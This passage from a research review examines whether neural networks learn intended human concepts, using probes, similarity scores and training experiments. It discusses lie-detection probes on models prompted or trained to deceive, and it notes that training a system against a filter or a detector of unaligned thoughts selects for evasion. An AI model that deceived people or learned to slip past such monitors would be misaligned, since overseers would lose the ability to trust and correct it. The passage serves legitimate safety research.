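| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same conversation | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
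| New probe: simple facts, negations and orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Even probes that stayed accurate with the same character prompt ranked the answers almost backwards on the obedience test. The new probe resembles the first one in the table, but it also trained on questions where the prompt orders the model to answer wrongly but the labels still follow the facts, and, less importantly, on one more topic, chemical symbols. Its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, because the researchers designed the training examples to separate truth from obedience. The 0.976 is better evidence, because the probe had not trained on any role-play. The model was the same throughout, so the improvement came largely from better-chosen examples.

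This is encouraging, but the list of substitutes is probably incomplete. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of the researchers' tests for substitutes but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

Researchers also disagree about which concept the probes should detect. Von Klinski and colleagues count a false answer given in character as a lie, because it misinforms the user as much as any other falsehood. Ying and colleagues label the false statements in their pretence set as honest. Both groups obtained linear probes from Llama 3.3 70B that fitted their own labels well. Linear probes can apparently find either concept in the model's representations, so researchers have to decide which one they mean before labelling the data.

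The hardest case is a model trained to deceive. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models. When the prompt told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney then tested the detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, whose written reasoning confirmed those beliefs. The three detectors that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models. The fourth, a judge that read the reasoning, remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in the reasoning.

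These low scores could mean either that the truth had become unreadable or that the probes had learned a substitute for it. Jayabahu's remedy would help to distinguish these explanations, but it needs labelled examples of the model deceiving someone. People monitoring a model that hasn't yet been caught deceiving anyone may have none.

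## Training experiments on which concepts a network adopts

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing networks that were already trained. Two such networks may resemble each other because they share data, architecture, size or tasks, and the comparison can't separate these causes. Researchers who train the networks themselves can change one condition at a time, but they usually work with small networks and artificial worlds.

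### Seven tasks about the same cities

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested the argument that learning many tasks leaves a network fewer possible representations. The experiment used the map positions of 5,075 real cities, each named with a random number. Small six-layer transformers learned to complete lines such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769" without ever receiving the positions. Besides distance, there were six other tasks: finding the area of a triangle, an angle, a compass direction and a perimeter, and determining whether a city lies inside a shape formed by other cities and whether two line segments cross.

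Models trained on one task each arranged the cities in very different ways. CKA similarity between them went as low as 0.48, even leaving out the crossing task, which no model could learn when trained on it alone. When each model trained on two tasks, CKA rose to about 0.85, even between models with no task in common. A third task raised it only a little more. Every model trained on 42 million lines in total, so the models with more tasks didn't train for longer, although they had more distinct lines to learn from.

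This is good evidence that training on a variety of tasks causes convergence under favourable conditions. Here, all the tasks depended on the same two facts about each city, and all the models had the same architecture. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel report theory and experiments in which agents that solve many classification tasks well represent the underlying factors along roughly perpendicular directions.

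By the end of training, a linear probe could recover the cities' positions almost perfectly from every single-task model except the one for crossing. A linear head could therefore separate northern cities from southern ones even in models that CKA rated as dissimilar. Training on more tasks made the map more prominent. In the model trained on all seven, the cities' representations already resembled a world map along the directions of greatest variation.

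The crossing task is the clearest case of training changing which rules a network can learn in practice. The architecture could express the crossing rule, but models trained on a million examples of crossing alone never learned it. Models trained on crossing together with any other task did. Park suspects that training on the other task gives the model a map it can use for crossing.

### A hundred new cities

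Park then trained the seven-task model further on data about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, collectively called Atlantis. The new data had 100,000 lines involving these cities, all from one task, mixed with a smaller number of the old lines. If the model had a single map, training on one task should be enough to place the new cities on it, and the other six tasks should then work for them too.

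After training on angles, the model could use the new cities in all the other tasks to a significant extent, but after training on distances, it could use them only for distances. Park also trained the model on all 21 pairs of tasks, expecting each pair to do as well as the better of its two tasks alone. Pairs that included distance did worse.

Park fitted a linear probe to 4,000 ordinary cities and used it to find where the model had placed the new cities of Atlantis. The errors were nearly ten times as large when distance was one of the training tasks. A model trained on Atlantis from the start placed those cities as accurately as any others, so their mid-ocean position didn't explain the errors. A model with about four times as many parameters still did worse when the training tasks included distance.

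A linear head trained on the ordinary cities to recognise "west of Greenwich" may misclassify many cities in Atlantis, all of which is west of Greenwich, if the model learned about Atlantis through distances. A head can therefore read a concept correctly for everything the model learned at first and fail on things it learned later. Developers also add knowledge to large models by further training, so the same thing could happen there, but these experiments don't measure how often. Park doesn't know why distance causes the trouble. Models trained only on the distance task were the least similar to the other single-task models, but that is only a correlation.

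### The inductive bias probe

A linear probe can show that a rule is available in a representation. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, wanted to know which rule a model reaches when it learns something new from a few examples. Their inductive bias probe works like this for a board game:

1. Choose the state that the model is supposed to track, such as the position of every disc on the board.
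2. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and use these labels for 100 sequences of moves. Sequences that lead to the same board get the same label.
3. Train a copy of the model further on the 100 examples, then record its answers for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 trained copies.
5. Compare the copies' answers for pairs of sequences.

The comparison gives two scores, which Vafa and colleagues rescale so that 0 means no information and 1 is perfect:

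respecting states = how often two inputs with the same state get the same answer

distinguishing states = how often two inputs with different states get different answers

Both are necessary, because a model that always answers "1" respects every state and distinguishes none.

Suppose the states in the example of the two doctors are "agree" and "disagree", and the cases (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) are labelled. If the two states have different labels, a linear head on the two reports gives (1,1) the opposite answer to (0,0), although the doctors agree in both cases. The test catches this error by giving the head a low score for respecting states.

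Training experiments measure the effective hypothesis set more directly than the other methods in use, because they run the learning process and record the rules it produces. Similarity scores and linear probes examine only the representation, so we have to guess what training would do with it. However, the results of training experiments depend on the learner. Training a whole network further can produce different rules from training a linear head on a frozen network. The experimenter also has to specify the state in advance.

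### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues' main example is planetary motion. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its R² on new solar systems was above 0.9999. Under Newton's laws, the state that determines an orbit consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, so they labelled small datasets with simple functions of that state and applied the inductive bias probe. The transformer scored poorly. Copies of it trained on these datasets often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

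The researchers also trained the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which should be proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that the model's predictions implied. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A simple model given the true state produced the correct law on all five samples.

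The simulated planets were so light that their masses hardly affected their orbits. A network could therefore predict the orbits perfectly without representing the masses, and then it couldn't know the force. This explains at most part of the failure. In a test on our own solar system, Vafa and colleagues removed the effect of mass by scaling each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, and the predictions were still poor. A second network, trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, also implied a wrong law.

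So a network can predict almost perfectly in a world governed by a simple law without the law's central concept becoming easy for it to learn. A linear probe might still be able to read force from the frozen network, since the probe would be a different learner from the network itself.

The researchers ran a smaller test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, language models from 2025 that newer ones have since replaced. They gave each model five orbits of 450 points, with the true force at ten points in each orbit, and asked for the missing numbers without saying that they were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law must have appeared many times in the models' training data, so they presumably had trouble recognising that it applied.

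### Which Othello concepts become easy

For the game of Othello, Vafa and colleagues compared a transformer that had first learned to predict moves with an identical one that started from random weights. They ran the inductive bias probe on both, then trained both to answer three simple questions about the board:

| Test | Random start | Trained on moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting states | 0.708 | 0.703 |
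| Distinguishing states | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does Black have more discs in the top or bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does Black have more discs along the edge? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

The model trained on moves predicted a legal move 99.9% of the time, but this training did not improve the first score and lowered the second. Different boards can allow the same legal moves, and Vafa and colleagues found that the trained copies were less likely to distinguish two such boards (0.458) than two boards with different legal moves (0.625). Predicting moves doesn't require a model to distinguish boards that allow the same ones. Linear probes of an earlier Othello model could read almost every disc as "mine" or "yours", so probes may be able to read the board from a model that doesn't use it to generalise.

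Training on moves made all three questions easier to learn, although the scores for random labels had not improved. People's concepts are more like "Black has more discs", which follows a simple rule, than like random labels, which do not. A poor result on the inductive bias probe is therefore limited evidence that a network has not learned a particular intended concept.

Vafa and colleagues say that models with better scores also learned the three concepts better. But they report the correlations without signs, and the correlations calculated from their tables are negative, about −0.48 for accuracy on the first question and −0.96 for the third. The −0.96 correlation depends heavily on one untrained network. Their data don't establish that a good score predicts success with simple concepts.

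### Two networks that draw the same skull

Networks can also organise the same rule in different ways. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input.

One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose the most interesting of 15 pictures, an evolutionary algorithm made variations of the network that drew it, and the visitor chose again. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent, the usual training method, to train a second network with the same architecture to reproduce the skull, starting from random weights. The two pictures look identical.

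Each unit responds to positions, so its activity can also be displayed as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate units corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the other network, the layers were a patchwork and symmetry appeared only at the output. Changing one weight in the bred network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while the same kind of change in the other network distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the other network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation", in which one concept is split into several unconnected pieces that also interfere with other concepts.

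The trained network might still contain the same concepts, spread over combinations of units. Kumar and colleagues looked at principal components and changed weights in random directions, and the disorder remained. They did not fit linear heads for concepts such as "mouth", which would have been the more relevant test for teaching. Such a concept is easy to read from the bred network, but it may also be possible to read it from the trained one.

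Two aspects of how the network was bred may explain its human-like parts. People chose the pictures at every step, so their taste shaped the network, somewhat as human similarity judgements reshaped image models in the experiments by Muttenthaler and colleagues. The network also learned in a different order, with symmetry appearing among the skull's ancestors long before the skull did. The evolutionary algorithm alone doesn't seem to be the reason, because in an earlier study that Kumar and colleagues describe, the same kind of algorithm produced more bloated networks when it had to reach a fixed target picture.

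Training a network on a single picture does little to teach it that skulls are symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might unify the representation, and Park's results make this somewhat more plausible. For large models, they have only hints from behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got the total wrong every time for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 doesn't make this mistake. It may have learned one concept of addition, or only enough separate pieces to cover the usual cases, and we can't tell which from correct answers to familiar questions.

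### Models that are alike where they fail

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, examined much larger networks but didn't train any, so the study can't isolate causes as well as the others. It tests whether models with similar representations also reason similarly. They gave 800 problems on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They grouped the problems by how many of 14 core models solved them and compared the models' representations of each group.

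The models were more alike on the problems that most of them got wrong (CKA 0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). The two largest models showed the same pattern. The difference varied by subject, from 0.110 for science and 0.084 for misconceptions to 0.007 for common sense. For mathematics it reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

Usama and Chang used CKA without correcting for chance. With 201 hard problems, two sets of 2,048 random numbers per problem would score about 0.91, so the high scores are weak evidence of similarity, though real representations have a lower chance level. The gap between hard and easy problems is more believable because the neighbour score also showed it (0.645 against 0.584). These models can agree closely on problems they get wrong, like the materials models that collapsed onto one representation of unfamiliar molecules.

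They also split each model's layers at the first point where a probe could predict whether the model's answer would be correct. CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that language models take in problems in similar ways but reason about them differently. The late layers may differ partly because each model is preparing to output a word from its own vocabulary. Either way, a concept that a linear head can read from a late layer of one model may not be readable from a late layer of another.

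The evidence that models don't use what they share is weaker. A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly was 66% accurate when transferred between models, but always guessing the more common outcome would be 62.9% accurate. Removing the directions that the probes relied on changed 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in a broader one. Deleting such uninformative directions would be unlikely to change many answers, and predicting whether it will be right isn't a step in a model's reasoning anyway.

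One of their comparisons did vary training. The same architectures had an average CKA of 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training, and they shared more neighbours before training. Training made these models less alike, whereas in Park's experiment training on more tasks made models more alike. The results are compatible because Park compared trained models only with each other. But some of the resemblance between language models must come from their shared architecture, and that resemblance is not evidence that they have learned the same concepts.

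## From shared representations to the intended concept

Suppose a team wants to teach a network one concept, such as "this message would harm the user". No published similarity score or probe covers that concept, so the team has to reason from networks in general to this case. The arguments on both sides come mostly from essays and online discussions by AI safety researchers, who are usually thinking of systems far more capable than those in the experiments.

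### Why a good predictor might represent what people value

Wentworth's argument for "alignment by default" is that a network that predicts the world well enough must predict people, and people act on what they value. The network could memorise people's behaviour case by case, but modelling them as pursuing certain things is much more efficient. A good enough predictor should therefore contain a model of what people value, and further training would only have to connect the network's behaviour to that model.

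A comment under Wentworth's post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) extends this to what people would value if they thought harder. People's values change in fairly regular ways as they grow up, so a predictor would benefit from representing where they are heading, just as knowing the right answer to a maths problem makes it easier to forecast students' mistakes. Another commenter objects that what people say they value differs from what they pursue, and that neither is coherent enough to extend to unfamiliar circumstances. A predictor would need to represent both what people say they value and what they pursue, so a network may contain several versions of "what people value", and its developers would have to choose one.

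Pretraining on human text gives a more direct reason for optimism, because a language model has probably formed some representation of honesty and fairness before anyone trains it to act on them. This makes training different from evolution, which pessimists often compare it with. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception, and our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that selection could have turned into a motive.

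Both arguments are about whether the information is present. They don't show that a linear head can read it at the layer where the team attaches one, or that training will select it. According to the comment that predicts explicit representations of human values, there is also little reason to expect the system's own goals to be related to them.

### The case for alien concepts

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the opposite. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he writes that the contents of GPT-3 are "very likely, incredibly alien" and would not translate well into human thinking even if we could see them. That passage gives no argument, but the online essay *Some thoughts on human abstractions* offers some reasons. People are bad at predicting the next token, and much of the training text is log files and other data that no person wrote. One common way of splitting text into tokens also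 gives "tree" four unrelated tokens depending on capitals and spacing, while different meanings of the word share a token.

The evidence from current networks counts against the strongest version of this view. Crowdworkers found a shared meaning in most of the dimensions that image models have in common, and linear probes can read many human-labelled concepts from language models. But the crowdworkers could not make sense of most of the least universal dimensions, so networks may well have both human and alien concepts. Yudkowsky's prediction is also about systems much more powerful than these.

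Wentworth thinks the prediction is probably wrong, but he gives Yudkowsky a 10% to 20% chance of being basically right. In the extreme case, the system cannot represent a human concept faithfully, perhaps because the translation into its internal terms would be too long to fit. No training could then make it follow instructions as people mean them. Wentworth finds it more realistic that a translation exists but is long, so developers would need great precision to instil it.

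The bound that Wilson uses gives a rough estimate of how many labels are enough to teach a concept with a long description. If a concept takes 10,000 bits to specify in a network's terms, its weight is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and about 350,000 labels are enough for the same 0.1 margin as before. That is ten times as many as for a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. So a concept can be more or less alien, and it becomes practically unteachable when the labels cost more than people will pay.

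Yudkowsky and Wentworth seem to disagree less about training than about concepts. In a reply that appears to be his, Yudkowsky says he also doubts that machine learning can reliably point a system in any direction its builders intend, even if a fairly short translation exists. He guesses that more of their disagreement is about this, but Wentworth answers that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do it either.

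### What people call a tree

*Some thoughts on human abstractions* assumes that a network will learn a human concept and considers which one. People use some mental procedure to decide whether something is a tree, and a good enough fake can fool it. A network that predicts what people do benefits from modelling this procedure, including its mistakes. It benefits much less from representing whether the object is actually a tree, because a person who mistakes a papier-mâché tree for a real one will behave as if it were real.

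Suppose people label 1,000 objects as trees or not, and they mistake ten fakes for trees. The rule "looks like a tree to a person" fits all 1,000 labels, while "is a tree" gets ten wrong. Training therefore favours the wrong rule, and more labels from the same people strengthen this effect. *AGI Ruin* makes the same point about human feedback in general. People's errors are systematic, so the best explanation of their answers also predicts their errors.

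A learner that asks questions is no safer here. It discards every rule that contradicts a label, so it discards the intended concept the first time a person labels a fake tree "tree", even when realizability holds. The remaining rules may then all agree about the next fake, in which case the learner won't ask about it.

The essay also questions whether "actually a tree" is well defined. One could define it as whatever people would conclude after studying enough biology, but their conclusions might never settle, or might settle on something else. This worry seems exaggerated for trees, since botanists can cut a specimen open, but it is more serious for "fair".

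Collin Burns, one of the developers of contrast-consistent search, argues that the real concept should be simple to specify. A modest list of correct answers to questions that no person can yet answer, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, would separate "true" from "what people believe", so the extra information needed to specify truth can't exceed the length of the list. Nobody has such a list, and the essay replies that a short specification can require an enormous computation, so the concept might still be very hard for a network to learn.

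The essay's case for optimism depends on a different possibility, that the system's own best model of the world already represents trees and that using this representation could be easier than simulating a human labeller. The essay offers little evidence on language models, but probing experiments are relevant. Linear probes on one language model could fit either of two definitions of a lie, depending on the labels, so the intended concept and a near substitute can both be available. To pick out the intended one, the labels have to include cases where the two differ.

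### From objects to values

Most of the good results concern objects, places and broad categories, and there are reasons to think these are the easy cases. In a reply that appears to be his, Yudkowsky says it wouldn't be surprising to find that an AI has distinct thoughts about electrons. He predicts that AI and human concepts will match less well for actions, and much less well for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own mind. "Easy to understand" is an example. People treat ease as a property of the thing they are trying to understand, but it depends on the effort a human brain has to make, and an AI may have nothing like effort. On this view, human values and corrigibility (a system's willingness to let people correct it) are heavily reflective.

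The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* divides concepts differently. It argues that once a system can reliably pick out dogs or tables, its concepts of them will probably stay roughly human as it improves, because there may be no better way to identify them than by the features people use. Theoretical concepts are very likely to become alien, just as physicists have replaced the ancient Greeks' ideas about matter while the concept of a dog has hardly changed. Specialised concepts, such as a pawn in chess, serve purposes that people invented, and a system with other purposes will probably invent different concepts.

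AlphaZero supports both halves of that prediction for specialised concepts. Its network represented many human chess concepts without training on human games, and it also represented some that grandmasters lacked. But AlphaZero was trained to win at chess, which is also the goal of human players. "Harm" and "consent" serve human purposes too, and a system trained without human data would be much less likely to develop them.

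Language models have a better reason to represent human concepts. One commenter points out that people could learn to predict what an extraterrestrial species finds easy to understand, or considers ethical, without thinking as it does. In the same way, a network could represent "easy for people to understand" as a fact about people, even if different things are easy for the network. This argument seems good for networks trained on human text, which is full of evidence about human minds, and it makes it plausible that they represent human values. But finding that networks represent dogs and cities is not evidence that they also represent values.

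There is little direct evidence on whether networks learn the intended concept. Probes have detected ambition, democracy and envy in short passages, and truth probes have transferred to ethical statements, but both tests used cases with clear labels. Disputed cases are harder. In the same discussion, one person offered "marriage" as a concept that doesn't depend on the thinker. Another replied that after a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say the couple had never been married, while others would say they had. Because people's concepts vary, a probe for "married" could be accurate on nearly every couple, and it could still be unclear whose concept the probe had learned.

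### Cases the labels leave out

A network that applies a concept well to ordinary cases can still misapply it to unusual ones, and ordinary testing will rarely reveal this. Suppose one case in 10,000 is unusual and a head gets all of these wrong. Its error rate rises by 0.01 percentage points, and a test set of 2,000 cases has an 82% chance of containing no unusual cases.

*AGI Ruin* explains why training may never repair such a flaw. A false belief about the world makes a system's predictions worse, so training corrects it. But training doesn't correct a goal that matches the developers' goal on every case they test and differs elsewhere. This distinction is sound, but it applies more to a system's goals than to its representations. A language model that misjudges what people call unfair makes worse predictions, so training corrects it, as long as people have written about such cases.

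Unusual cases may also become common. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects that AI will change the world a great deal and that people will have to work out how to extend their concepts to the changed world, probably with help from AI. If the kind of case that used to occur once in 10,000 made up half of all cases, the same head would be wrong half the time.

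Some of these cases have no correct label yet. Before mechanical ventilators, a person whose brain had stopped working soon stopped breathing too, so nobody had to say which of the two made someone dead. Ventilators could keep a person breathing after their brain had stopped working, so doctors and legislators had to decide. Older labels could not have determined the answer, and a learner with the right hypothesis set would still have needed people to decide. This is a reason to prefer learners that detect when their candidate rules give different answers, provided that the candidates include rules for both answers.

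### Choosing the highest score

A linear head gives every case a score. People can use the score to sort the cases that come along, or a system can search for the case with the highest score, and a small flaw matters much more in a search. Suppose 1% of candidates are false instances that the head scores above every genuine one, and a system draws n candidates independently and picks the top scorer. It picks a genuine instance only if the n candidates include none of these false ones, so

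chance that the top scorer is false = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Candidates | Chance that the top scorer is false |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

The calculation depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose instead that half the candidates are genuine, and the head accepts all of them plus false candidates amounting to 1% of the total. Then about 2% of accepted candidates are false (0.01 / 0.51). If their scores have the same distribution as those of the genuine ones, the top scorer is also false about 2% of the time, however long the search runs.

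Evidence from image networks is mixed. When Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues examined VGG-16's "animal" dimension, the photographs with the highest scores looked right, and errors appeared among those with lower scores. But tiny changes to the pixels can make a classifier confident that an apple is a toaster. Images that wrongly get top scores seem to be rare among natural photographs but easy to construct. A linear head is especially vulnerable because its score rises without limit as a representation moves in the direction of the head's weights. A search for the highest score therefore tends to lead away from the examples that people labelled.

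Real candidates aren't independent, either. Near-copies count as fewer than n draws, which makes a false winner less likely. A system that improves its candidates step by step towards a higher score makes one more likely, because it can reach a rare false instance much sooner than random drawing would.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith agrees that alien motives, and perhaps even minor flaws in human-like ones, are a problem in a system that optimises extremely hard for long-term goals, but he argues that nobody needs to build such a system. A comment on *Some thoughts on human abstractions* similarly suggests that the concept people actually apply, including their mistakes, may be good enough for a system that isn't optimising very hard.

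A gentler way to use a concept is as a filter, where a system proposes actions for other reasons and a head rejects the bad ones. With the same 1% flaw and half the proposals genuine, the first accepted proposal is false about 2% of the time, however long the search. The filter protects less when genuine proposals are rare. If only one in 1,000 is genuine, 91% of accepted proposals are false. Protection also weakens if developers train the proposing system to get past the filter, because training then rewards proposals that exploit the filter's errors. *AGI Ruin* similarly warns that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly selects for thoughts that are harder to detect.

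### A test for one concept

General arguments leave so much open that a team that cares about one concept would do better to test it directly in the network it plans to use. The hardest part is collecting labels on unusual cases. The team first writes down rival rules that match the concept on ordinary cases, such as "looks like a tree from the road" for trees or "is the answer the prompt asks for" for truth. It then finds or makes cases where each rival differs from the concept. People label these cases using a slower and more reliable method than a glance, such as cutting into the trunk. Several people should label each case, and where they disagree, the team has to decide what it means by the concept.

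Next, the team trains a linear head on ordinary and unusual cases together and keeps some of each kind for testing. If the head makes no mistakes on m held-out cases of one kind, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

error rate on that kind of case ≤ ln(1/δ) / m

If the head makes no mistakes on 300 cases of one kind, the upper limit on its error rate for that kind is 1%, with 95% confidence. To have 95% confidence in ten such limits at once, the team needs about 530 cases of each kind, again without a mistake. It should calculate each limit separately, because an average would hide a rare kind on which the head always fails. A low limit shows that the concept is realizable on that kind of case to within the stated error.

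The team must also check that the surviving rules disagree where they should, using the ordinary labels alone. For each unusual case, a computer checks which answers the linear rules that fit those labels can give. There are four possible results:

| Answers that some fitting rule gives | Effect on a learner that asks when rules disagree |
|---|---|
| Both | It asks a person, as intended |
| Only the intended answer | It answers correctly without asking |
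| Only the wrong answer | It answers wrongly without asking |
| Neither | No linear rule fits even the ordinary labels |

In the example of the two doctors, the scan on which both report a tumour gives the third result if the representation contains only their reports, and the first result if it also contains the product of those reports.

Disagreement alone proves little, because rules fitted to too few labels disagree about nearly everything, so the team should also count how often the learner would ask about ordinary cases. Even if each unusual case has some rule that is right about it, one rule might not be right about all of them. The head trained on every kind of case checks for this.

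If a system will search for candidates that score high, the test needs to include a search too. For the top scorer among 1,000 random candidates to be genuine at least 95% of the time, at most about one candidate in 19,500 can be a false instance that outscores the genuine ones. To be 95% confident of that, people would have to check roughly 58,000 random candidates and find no such instance. This check covers only random candidates, so for a system that steers its search, people should examine the top scorers from an equally strong search. The team should repeat the whole test after any further training of the network, because Park's model misplaced the cities it learned about later while its probe still worked on the old ones.
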